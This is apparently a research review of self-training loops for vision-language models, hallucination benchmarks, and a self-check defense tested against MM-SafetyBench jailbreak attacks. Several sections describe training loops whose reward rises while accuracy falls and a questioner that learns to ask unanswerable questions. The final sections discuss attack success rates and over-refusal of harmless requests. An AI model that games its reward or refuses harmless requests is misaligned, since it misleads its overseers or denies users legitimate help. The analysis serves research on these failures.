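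4. GRPO trains the solver on the questions that remain, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a photograph shows seven books on a shelf, one of them a thin paperback between two thick volumes. The questioner asks how many books there are, and the solver answers "six" three times and "seven" twice, so "six" becomes the pseudo-label. The confidence is 0.6, so the questioner earns a reward of 0.8 out of a possible 1 and the question passes the filter. If the solver gives the same five answers during training, each "six" has an advantage of 0.82 and each "seven" an advantage of −1.22. Training makes the miscount more likely, and the next vote might be four to one. The solver's reward goes up, which looks like progress unless someone checks the answer against the photograph.

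*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes two related loops. EvoLMM rewards the solver for agreeing with the majority among five samples, and Vision-Zero turns the exchange into a game with a checkable outcome.

### Gains in the first rounds

One reason to use these loops is that a vote is often more accurate than the individual answers. Suppose a solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. A large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer, and training on the vote's result can then raise the solver's accuracy on that question from 40% to nearly 100% without a human label.

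VisPlay's results over three rounds seem to support this. The table gives plain averages of the seven benchmark scores for each model:

| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 49.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.4 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 51.3 |

The two Qwen models ended well above where they started, although the 7B model lost most of its first gain in round 2. MiMo-VL ended about a point below where it started. The averages printed in the paper mostly differ from the ones used here, and show MiMo-VL gaining two points. Training the questioner also helped less than one might expect. With an untrained questioner, the 7B solver averaged 46.1, higher than in the first or second round of the full loop.

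Part of the improvement has little to do with vision. The 3B model's score on HallusionBench rose from 32.8% to 91.8% after one round, probably because the untrained model had often failed to give a usable answer, as in the Vision-SR1 experiments. In *RISE*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested the same untrained 7B model with their own setup and measured 49.7% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, compared with the 23.1% listed in VisPlay. When they ran VisPlay themselves, the model improved on six of seven benchmarks, but by only about 2.3 points on average. The early gain is probably real but much smaller than originally reported.

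Marvo also improved in its first rounds of training. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) trains a VLM to write short Python programs that crop, enlarge or measure parts of an image. The questioner gets a higher reward when the solver succeeds with these tools and fails without them. Over three rounds, the overall score of a solver built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 36.6% to 43.7%.

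### The labels get worse

To estimate how many of VisPlay's pseudo-labels were correct, He and colleagues used another model, ChatGLM-Flash. The estimated share fell from 72% in the first round to 65% in the second and 61% in the third. Heakl and colleagues cite a similar fall, from 79% to 63%, for R-Zero, the text-only loop that Marvo builds on.

Harder questions explain only part of VisPlay's decline. The untrained model answered 39.0% of the first round's questions correctly and 36.0% of the third round's, so the questions got only slightly harder. Meanwhile, the solver had improved. The version that voted on the third set answered 41.5% of it correctly, slightly more than the first voter's 39.0% on the first set, yet its votes were 11 points less accurate. This would happen if the solver's wrong answers had become more alike, because a vote can cancel errors only when they differ. The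 evidence is weak, though, because the percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per round, and ChatGLM-Flash may have made mistakes too.

Marvo provides a longer record. Yang and colleagues continued it to eight rounds and had Qwen3.8-27B check the questions used to train the solver. In round 1, 68.5% had a correct answer attached, and in round 4 the figure was still 67.1%. Then it dropped quickly:

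| | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions with a correct answer | 58.7% | under 47% | under 47% | 43.6% |
| V* (small details in large photographs) | 77.5 | 78.5 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| MathVision-Mini (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 24.0 | 23.4 | 23.7 |
| TIR-Bench (tasks that need image tools) | 21.7 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 21.0 |
| WeMath (mathematics with diagrams) | 63.2 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

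Scores peaked by round 6 on three of the four benchmarks and in round 8 on WeMath. They fell much less than label accuracy on the training questions. The largest drop in the table, on V* from round 6 to round 7, amounts to 12 of 191 questions in a single run. A checker that errs more on difficult questions would exaggerate the decline in label accuracy, but a 25-point fall is hard to attribute to the checker alone. Most of the decline in scores came after that fall.

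Majority voting can't be the whole cause, because in Marvo the questioner writes the answer along with the question. The solver tries each question four times, and the program drops the question if all four attempts match the questioner's answer or none do. This filter is weak because a solver guessing at random among four options would match a wrong answer at least once in four attempts 68% of the time.

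Yang and colleagues also analyze the loop as a game between the two copies. Under their assumptions, it settles only when the solver always gives the questioner's answer. The copies can also meet this condition when both are wrong in the same way, so the analysis does not rule out shared errors.

### Why voting strengthens errors

The clearest explanation comes from research on text models. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with rewards that need no known answers, such as agreement with the majority. They didn't test VLMs, but the arithmetic of voting is the same when a question includes an image.

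Let $p$ be the probability that the solver gives the majority answer. Training rewards that answer with 1 and every other with 0, and charges a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimized this objective, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

so the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of counting six books goes from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. The probability of "seven" falls from 40% to 3%. Real training takes smaller steps, but in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more probable, the model ends up giving that answer every time. Whether the answer is correct appears nowhere in the formula.

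The same process produces the early gains. When the right answer is the model's most common one, even by a small margin, training on the majority vote makes the model give it almost every time. On a fixed set of questions, repeated rounds can therefore raise accuracy to about the share of questions on which the first majority was right. Further gains have to come from practice on one question improving the answers to others.

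In the experiments, a small Qwen3 model trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority votes worked about as well as the true answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the settings delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and the most stable version lasted about 1,000 training steps.

Training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. In one test, the majority answer was wrong on nearly all of 32 problems, yet the model improved on two competition benchmarks, so a small number of wrong labels doesn't always do harm. He and colleagues think that a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behavior. A loop that generates thousands of new questions each round probably lacks this protection.

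These loops also favor the questions on which a vote is least reliable. In VisPlay, the questioner's reward is highest when the vote share is 50%, and the filter drops labels with a share above 75%. If a label's vote share equaled its chance of being right, no label that passed the filter would have more than a 75% chance of being right, so labels that are 72% correct are already close to the limit. Real votes can be more or less accurate than their share suggests, but the reward does not favor questions where they are more accurate.

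A questioner can also split the vote by asking something the picture can't answer. Almost any solver will give scattered guesses when asked "How many pages do these books have in total?" Xu and colleagues found that, without controls, the questioner in their own loop increasingly asked for estimates of quantities, and the share of questions that were both valid and correctly labeled fell below 10%.

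### Filtering questions and repairing the vote

RISE is Xu and colleagues' attempt to stop this decline. It switches between training the questioner and training the solver every 5 steps instead of every 20, so each copy adapts to a recent version of the other. The current solver also acts as a supervisor, checking first whether each question can be answered from the image and then whether the majority answer looks correct. A bonus for neglected question types keeps the questioner from asking only for counts and estimates.

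The table shows the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven benchmarks, weighted by their size. The untrained model scored 48.2.

| | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long phases, no supervisor | 49.6 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Short phases, no supervisor | 50.4 | 50.4 | 44.9 |
| Short phases with supervisor | 50.6 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Full method | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

Switching more often sped up the early gains, but without the supervisor it also made the score collapse below its starting point. With the supervisor, the score held up. Measured against Qwen3.5-Plus's judgments, the supervisor caught about 90% of bad examples, and about 70% of the examples it rejected were bad. Neither figure clearly declined during training.

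This looks surprising next to Jin and colleagues' finding that small VLMs accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on medical images. One likely reason is that many of RISE's bad examples were vague or unanswerable questions. A model can detect that a photograph doesn't show page counts even if it would miss the thin paperback again. The runs also lasted only 60 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable text model collapsed after roughly 1,000, so they can't show that filtering prevents collapse in the long run.

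Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, try to fix the vote itself, again with text models. After an ordinary vote, they briefly train a temporary copy of the model to make its favored words less likely, then take a second vote with the copy. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. If "six" falls from 60% in the first vote to 30% in the second, while "seven" rises from 40% to 50%, the harmonic means are 0.40 and 0.44, so the label becomes "seven".

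The method could overturn a correct majority in the same way, and its overall benefit was small. Qwen3-8B averaged 50.9% on eight benchmarks with this method, 50.2% with plain voting, and 53.5% when trained on the true answers.

### Computing answers from a description of the image

In September 2026, Heakl and colleagues replaced the vote with a calculation. In their method, VQS, the VLM still has to read the image, but a program works out the answer:

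1. One copy of the VLM, the parser, turns the image into a structured record. For a photograph, the record lists objects with their attributes, positions and relations. For a chart, it is a table of values.
2. A program fills in a question template from the record and computes the answer. It might subtract one bar's value from another's and ask how much higher the first bar is. The parser then rewords the question.
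3. The parser's model checks each fact behind the answer separately, for example whether the first bar really reads 340. The program drops the question if any fact fails.
4. The program also drops questions that the model can usually answer without the image, and questions that the solver always or never gets right.
5. GRPO trains the solver to match the computed answers.

Checking single facts also improves the parser. It produces four records for each image and is trained on the one with the largest share of confirmed facts, if that share is clearly above the average. Measured against human annotations, the parser's accuracy rose by 5.0 points on photographs, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams. Because people made these annotations independently of the training loop, the gains are good evidence that a model can improve its reading of images from its own checks.

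Heakl and colleagues then had people check the labels for 500 questions, divided equally among photographs, charts, diagrams and infographics:

| Source of the label | Labels that were correct | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 92.0% |
| Model judge | 82.2% | 90.8% |
| VQS | 94.4% | 76.0% |

About 24% of the majority labels and 18% of the model judge's labels were therefore wrong, compared with 6% for VQS. Out of every 100 questions, majority voting kept about 70 correct labels and 22 wrong ones, while VQS kept about 72 correct and 4 wrong. VQS discarded more questions, so some of its advantage could come from being stricter, but it still kept no fewer correct labels than majority voting.

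Using the same model as both checker and parser is the weak point. Heakl and colleagues tested the checker with 247 false claims, made by changing a number or a label, and it rejected 244 of them. It did much worse on the parser's own errors. A hand count found that about 12% of the trained parser's claims were wrong, but the checker rejected fewer than 6% of the parser's claims in another sample. If the two samples are comparable, it accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Four other models disagreed with the checker most often about arrows in diagrams, where at least two of them rejected 27% of the claims it had accepted.

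Omissions are a further problem. If the parser lists six of the seven books, the checker can confirm all six and the count will still be wrong. Catching that error would require a separate check for missing books.

### The comparison on Qwen3-VL

Heakl and colleagues also trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL with VQS and with earlier loops. The table shows the average gain in points over ten benchmarks:

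| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | 0.26 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| EvoLMM | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Vision-Zero | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| VISE | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.66 |
| VQS | 3.18 | 2.32 | 2.43 |

VISE, the best of the earlier methods, rewards a model for locating the same object after a known change to the image, and it has no questioner. VQS gained more than twice as much at every size and improved three models from other families by 1.5 to 1.8 points. VQS's developers ran this comparison, and developers usually know how to get better results from their own method than from a competing one, so an independent test could find a smaller gap.

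The gains were also uneven. Two benchmarks, MMMU and ScienceQA, accounted for about half of VQS's total gain for the 2B and 8B models and two-thirds for the 4B model. Both include many questions that require combining several facts from a chart or diagram, a skill the more complex templates train. The result for questions about whether an object is present, which test the skill closest to avoiding an invented mouse, fell by 0.2 points. This was the worst change for any family of templates.

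VQS probably leads for reasons beyond its more accurate labels. When an untrained parser supplied the records, 13% of the answers were wrong and the 2B solver ended up 1.2 points below its starting score. Heakl and colleagues attribute this drop to the wrong answers, but the loops based on majority votes slightly improved 2B solvers, even though about 24% of majority labels were wrong in the human check. The kinds of questions and errors must matter too.

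VQS uses no human answers, but people also wrote its 70 families of templates, using their knowledge of which questions are worth asking and how to compute the answers. The 2B model gained 3.18 points with all 70 families and 1.9 with only 10, and the gain was still rising at 70. When the model wrote the programs instead, the average score fell by a point, because only 85% of its questions matched what its programs computed.

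*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, November 2026) reverses the order by choosing the answer before the image exists. The model writes a question and an answer similar to a test question, then makes a picture to fit. For the bookshelf, it would set the answer to seven books and then draw them. The label is correct if the drawing matches it. For charts and diagrams, a human-written program does the drawing, which makes errors less likely.

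Fine-tuning on these examples raised scores on 17 benchmarks by an average of 6.4% in relative terms, compared with 0.6% for reinforcement learning on majority votes. Showing the examples in the prompt instead raised scores by 7.0%, and much of the benefit may therefore come from demonstrating the task. The experiment covers only one round of self-made data, so it doesn't test whether quality would hold up over repeated rounds.

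### Testing whether a loop can continue

VQS provides the best evidence so far of improvement over repeated rounds with computed labels. On the same images, the 2B model's gain grew from 3.18 points after the first cycle to 3.41 after the second and 3.84 after the third. But three cycles are too few to rule out a later decline, since Marvo's training questions were still about as accurate in round 4 as in round 1. Humans checked VQS's labels for only one cycle.

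A more convincing experiment would repeat a run of at least ten rounds several times, with a fixed set of images and programs. After each round, people would check about 500 randomly chosen labels, enough to estimate accuracy to within about four percentage points. The current model would also relabel the first round's questions. A drop in accuracy on those questions would mean that training had strengthened the model's errors, while a drop only on new questions would mean that the questioner was the cause.

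Other runs would each add one source of information, such as new images, new templates or a few hundred human corrections per round. If the closed loop matched these runs, it would not need the extra information. If it leveled off while one of them continued to improve, the closed loop would be missing the information added in that run.

A higher benchmark average wouldn't show that the model had learned anything new, because sharpening its existing preferences also raises the average. Researchers could instead test it on questions that the starting model got wrong in all of several hundred attempts. Voting can't select an answer that never appears among the samples, so steady gains on these questions, measured against human answers, would be strong evidence that repeated training does more than sharpen existing preferences.

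## What the reported gains show about accuracy and safety

A reported gain is the difference between two scores, and both depend on how researchers ran the test. For example, Zhou and colleagues developed CSR, which adds a CLIP score to a model's own confidence, and report that it lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S to 21.0%. Yang and colleagues list CSR at 30.6% and training on their own debiased score at 27.1%. Whether CSR beats Yang and colleagues' method therefore depends on which CSR figure is used.

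### Three scores for one method

Lu and colleagues give a third figure for CSR in their comparison with APASI, the method that injects invented sentences into a model's captions. These are the CHAIR-S figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the three papers:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 48.8% | 51.0% |
| POVID | 35.2% | 35.2% | 33.6% |
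| RLAIF-V | – | 21.2% | 20.8% |
| CSR | 21.0% | 30.6% | 28.0% |

CHAIR tests typically use 500 photographs, so chance can shift a score near 27% by about 4 points in either direction. This could explain the small differences in the other rows, but not the spread of almost 10 points for CSR.

The number of training rounds explains part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues' 21.0% comes after three rounds. When Yang and colleagues compare the two methods on VILA, ten of the eleven scores they list for CSR match its published scores after one round, including a CHAIR-S of 29.2%. After three rounds, CSR reached 28.0% on VILA, slightly better than the debiased method's 28.5%. On LLaVA-1.5, however, the 30.6% they report for CSR matches none of its published rounds, so Yang and colleagues probably retrained CSR or tested it under other settings.

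Lu and colleagues' CHAIR score of 28.0% for CSR suggests that results depend on how the test is run. Their other scores for CSR, on MMBench, MM-Vet and LLaVABench, are the published scores from its third round. If the 28.0% belongs to that model, running CHAIR differently changed its score by 7 points, more than the 6.1 points between CSR's 21.0% and the debiased method's 27.1%.

The debiased method uses a single round of training, so the fairest comparison is with CSR's first round on LLaVA-1.5, which scored 26.6%. The debiased method's score of 27.1% differs by two or three captions out of 500, which is too few to establish which method makes captions more accurate. Still, the debiased method appears to get a similar result with about half the data and without CLIP.

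Copied results add to the problem. Zhou and colleagues took most of their competitors' scores from an earlier paper, and Yang and colleagues list the same CHAIR scores for four of those competitors. Copying avoids the risk of running a competitor's method badly, but it means comparing results from different test runs.

### Why one model scores both 22.4% and 48.8%

Yang and colleagues' two CHAIR-S scores for the untrained LLaVA-1.5, 22.4% in their test of choosing sentences and 48.8% in their test of training, probably reflect different limits on caption length. *OPERA* (2023), which introduced a decoding method of that name, ran CHAIR on the same models with two limits, using greedy decoding and the same prompt:

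| | CHAIR-S, up to 512 tokens | CHAIR-S, up to 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0% | 20.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 58.8% | 30.0% |

Yang and colleagues' lower baselines, 22.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and 29.0% for InstructBLIP, are close to those in the 64-token column. Their two results for LLaVA-1.5 are therefore compatible, but the 15.2% they reached by choosing sentences is not comparable to the 27.1% they reached by training.

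Even at similar lengths, the ranking of methods depends on who runs the test. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, OPERA made LLaVA-1.5 worse, raising its CHAIR-S from 22.4% to 26.4%, but OPERA's own paper reports a drop from 20.6% to 14.2%. *HALC* (2024), which presents another decoding method, reports a drop from 20.8% to 13.8%. By their developers' figures, all three methods cut the score by about a third, and Yang and colleagues' method has the highest final score, at 15.2%.

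Repeated runs would show how reliable such numbers are. The HALC paper reports five runs of every method, each with a different random seed. VCD averaged 23.3% on LLaVA-1.5 with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a single run could have made it look either helpful or harmful. Greedy decoding varied by only 0.08 points. A new sample of 500 photographs would have changed its score by nearly 2 points, so the runs probably reused the same images and understate the full uncertainty.

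### Fewer errors or fewer statements

CHAIR-S is the share of captions that contain at least one invented object, so it tends to rise with caption length. If each object a model names has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a caption that names ten objects has a 40% chance of containing an invention, and one that names five has a 23% chance. Cutting captions from ten objects to five would therefore almost halve CHAIR-S without making the model more accurate.

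CHAIR-I would stay at 5% in this example, but in practice it falls too, because hallucinations cluster near the end of a caption. In OPERA's tests, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-I dropped from 14.7% to 6.2% with the shorter limit.

Lu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions in their training set average 5.5 sentences. Deleting the fifth sentence of the model's test captions lowered CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 37.0%, while training with the standard version of APASI lowered it to 38.1%. MM-Vet and LLaVABench scores also rose with APASI, so the training did more than delete sentences. But a 13-point drop in CHAIR-S is not enough to show that a model describes images better, because deleting one sentence can lower the score by about as much.

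Some researchers therefore report output length. Over three rounds of CSR, the 7B model's captions became about 6% shorter, which is too little to explain its drop in CHAIR-S from 48.8% to 21.0%. The 13B model's results are much better evidence of accuracy, because its CHAIR-S fell from 48.3% to 28.0% while its captions became 20% longer. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) also reports that its method, INFUSE, keeps answers about the same length.

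A description can stay the same length and still lose content, because a model can replace objects with remarks about mood. One of Lu and colleagues' examples shows a black cat on a green couch. The untrained model adds a dining table, books and two potted plants that aren't in the image. The trained model leaves them out and ends with "The room appears to be well-lit and inviting." CHAIR can't count that sentence as an error, because the sentence names no object.

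Recall, which AMBER calls coverage, is a better check. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) therefore reports recall and length alongside CHAIR. Its method includes an adjustable early stop, and stopping sooner lowers both CHAIR and recall.

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods meant to reduce hallucination without retraining, on three 7B models. Hallucination and recall tended to fall together, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. No method clearly lowered hallucination while raising recall, though CAAC and CEI, both from Fazli's own group, lowered hallucination on CHAIR without losing recall. VCD and a similar method also contributed to the correlation by making captions more detailed, which raised both hallucination and recall.

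The methods didn't reliably help with other visual tasks either. Fazli and colleagues tested them on MMStar, a benchmark designed to exclude questions that a model can answer without the image. Accuracy on fine details rose by more than one point in only two of 18 combinations of method and model. One method raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points and lowered its science score by 10.4. Each category has only 250 questions, so changes of a few points may be noise. The results are therefore better evidence against a general benefit than for general harm.

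### Rewarding a model for what it mentions

Fazli and colleagues didn't test preference training. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, did, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They combine the hallucination rate $h$ and the coverage $c$ into one caption score, the harmonic mean of $1-h$ and $c$:

$$\text{caption score} = \frac{2\,(1-h)\,c}{(1-h)+c}$$

On AMBER, 4.9% of the objects in the untrained model's descriptions were absent from the image, and the descriptions covered 64.0% of the objects present, for a score of 76.5. A model that produces almost no text can't score well, because its coverage is near zero.

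| | AMBER caption score | Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.5 | 83.9% |
| DPO | 77.7 | 71.8% |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 82.9% |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 83.8% |
| SCAPO (Long and colleagues' method) | 82.8 | 87.4% |

GRPO made the descriptions worse by this measure. If it didn't increase hallucination, a score of 69.9 implies that coverage fell to about 54 or 55%. Long and colleagues give two reasons. GRPO assigns a single advantage value to a whole caption, so when a caption mentions a mouse that isn't in the image, training can also lower the probability of its correct words about the laptop and the cup. Most image labels also cover few kinds of objects, so many true statements receive no reward.

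SCAPO scores each part of a sentence separately. A part loses points if it names an invented object, loses a few if it names no object, and gains points if it correctly names a new object. In the desk caption, the words about the laptop and cup would gain points and the words about the mouse would lose them.

The rewards come from a list of 160 kinds of objects, each marked present or absent in 5,000 COCO photographs. Qwen3.6-27B made the list, and people checked 30 random photographs for each kind of object, repeating this until they found no errors. Thirty correct checks still allow an error rate of up to about 10%, but the checking took little human work for 800,000 labels.

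SCAPO lowered hallucination on AMBER only from 4.9% to 4.8%. Almost all of its gain there came from raising coverage to 73.2%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell more, from 39.6% to 33.3%, a difference of six answers.

The choice of labels determined what the model learned to mention. When Long and colleagues used only COCO's 80 labels in the reward, coverage of COCO objects rose from 64.3% to 78.8%, but coverage of the 160 kinds rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With all 160 kinds in the reward, coverage of those kinds reached 69.6%. A test based only on COCO's labels would have ranked the model trained with 80 labels higher on coverage.

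### From LLaVA-1.5 to newer models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and results on it don't reliably carry over to newer models. In their developers' experiments, mDPO and SymMPO greatly reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations, but both slightly lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's AMBER caption score. Han and colleagues' self-checking method also helped Qwen2.5-VL much less than LLaVA-1.5. APASI is a partial exception. It had a large effect on Qwen2-VL-7B and lowered LLaVA-1.6-7B's CHAIR-S by 9.3 points, but Lu and colleagues don't report coverage for either model.

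The same training can have opposite effects on detail in different models. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained an older and a newer model on the same 180,000 preference pairs. Because ordinary DPO learns mostly from easy pairs, their method estimates how hard each pair is to rank and lets the model change more on the harder ones.

| | Coverage on AMBER | Descriptions with a hallucination | LLaVABench |
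|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% | 36.4% | 63.8 |
| with DPO | 58.4% | 35.7% | 70.5 |
| with DA-DPO | 57.4% | 28.0% | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 74.8% | 70.4% | 80.0 |
| with DPO | 66.5% | 59.0% | 72.9 |
| with DA-DPO | 64.1% | 51.8% | 73.7 |

After training with DA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 became more accurate and more detailed. LLaVA-OneVision, trained the same way, hallucinated less but also described less, and its LLaVABench score fell. One plausible reason is that both models learned from the same preferred answers, which may have been more detailed than LLaVA-1.5's captions but less detailed than LLaVA-OneVision's. If so, developers would need to make new preference pairs for each new model.

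In the untrained rows, invented objects make up similar shares of the objects mentioned by LLaVA-OneVision (8.4%) and LLaVA-1.5 (7.8%). But LLaVA-OneVision, the newer model, names many more objects, so more of its descriptions contain at least one error. By that measure, it seems to hallucinate twice as often.

Object HalBench may also be too easy. INFUSE lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that contain a hallucinated object from 46.3% to 5.1%, and Qwen3-VL trained with the same method scored 4.1%. Qwen3-VL is a far more capable model, so a gap of one point suggests that the benchmark no longer separates strong models from weak ones after this kind of training.

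### Checking answers for harm

Accuracy and safety are separate goals. A model that correctly reads a stranger's address from a photograph is accurate but may still do harm. Training can also improve one without the other. For example, training on MM-RLHF's human rankings greatly reduced unsafe behavior but barely changed CHAIR-S, a measure of object hallucination.

Yang and colleagues apply their debiased score to safety by changing the question. Their method, fine-grained self-defense, leaves the model's weights unchanged:

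1. The model writes an answer. For each sentence, the same model receives the image and the sentence and says whether it contains harmful or unethical suggestions.
2. The program computes the debiased score for "Yes", which serves as the unsafe score $S_u$.
3. It compares $S_u$ with a threshold $T$, set in advance as the highest score of any sentence in 1,000 safe answers, rounded up to one decimal place. A highest score of 22.31 would give a threshold of 22.4.
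4. If a sentence exceeds $T$, the program has the model begin with "Sorry, answering the question will generate harmful content, because" and complete the explanation.

They tested the method on six categories of MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful requests with related images. They compared it with ECSO, an earlier defense that replaces the image with a text description when the model judges its own answer unsafe. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded:

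| | No defense | ECSO | Self-defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.1% | 34.6% | 19.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 49.2% | – | 25.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 84.6% | 44.9% | 24.7% |

These are large reductions for a method that needs no training and no second model, though about one attack in five still succeeded on LLaVA-1.5. Self-defense's advantage over ECSO varied by category. On LLaVA-1.5, nearly half of it came from a single category, in which 63.3% of attacks succeeded against ECSO and 21.8% against self-defense. ECSO did better on hate speech, where 20.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 26.2% for self-defense.

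Subtracting the blind score may have contributed nothing. In the ablations with $\alpha = 0.1$, it lowered the success rate by only 1.7 points, to 14.8%. The main result for the same model, benchmark and $\alpha$ is 19.3%, and this 4.5-point difference between two results for one setting is larger than the reduction. Most of the protection comes from asking the model about each sentence.

Yang and colleagues used MM-SafetyBench itself to compare this $\alpha$ of 0.1 with their value of 1 for captions. If they also used the benchmark to choose 0.1, the reported success rate is somewhat optimistic, and anyone applying the score to a new task would need labeled examples to set $\alpha$.

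### Zero false alarms

Self-defense flagged none of 1,000 safe test answers from any of the three models, while ECSO flagged 14.6% of the safe answers from InstructBLIP. False alarms matter because a defense could stop every attack by refusing everything, and reinforcement learning on refusal labels has made some VLMs refuse harmless requests.

The threshold almost guarantees this result on ordinary questions. If the 1,000 answers used to set it and the 1,000 test answers were random draws from the same source, the highest-scoring of all 2,000 would be equally likely to fall in either group. There would then be a 50% chance of no false alarms, and rounding the threshold up increases that chance. On average, there would be at most about one false alarm per 1,000 answers.

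The two groups partly overlap in origin. The threshold comes from questions in the models' training data, and the test answers come from seven datasets, of which COCO, VQA v2 and OKVQA also contributed to LLaVA-1.5's training. Others, such as MovieNet and Google Landmarks, did not, so the test doesn't just repeat the calibration. But all of these datasets are general collections of everyday images and questions, and few of the answers are likely to relate to harm.

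The harder cases are safe answers about dangerous things. If someone photographs two cleaning products and asks whether it's safe to store them together, a good answer would warn about toxic fumes. A result of zero on questions about landmarks and film scenes gives little indication of how often the method would suppress that warning.

Setting the threshold at the highest score also makes it depend on one unusual sentence. Adding safe answers can raise the threshold but never lower it, so a developer who added difficult ones to prevent false alarms might let more harmful answers through. A convincing test would include difficult safe questions and measure false alarms and successful attacks at several thresholds.

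### Language and human oversight

Yang and colleagues tested attacks only in English and don't claim that the defense works in other languages. A threshold set on English answers could be too high or too low for another language if the model scores the same content differently in that language. Yang and colleagues also warn that the method may miss subtle ethical problems and deliberate attacks.

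The safety test was not run on the model trained for faithfulness. The results therefore show that one scoring technique can serve both purposes, but not that training a model to describe images accurately makes it safer.

Part of their motivation is that human supervision may be of limited use for a future system more capable than people. Yet they caution that relying less on human labels could mean less human oversight, and that a model's judgment may not match human ethical standards. They want people to remain involved, especially in healthcare, law and education. In this method, the model that wrote the answer also checks it for harm, so a harm it fails to detect will pass both steps. Reviewing only the flagged answers would never reveal these misses, so people would also have to read a sample of the unflagged ones.
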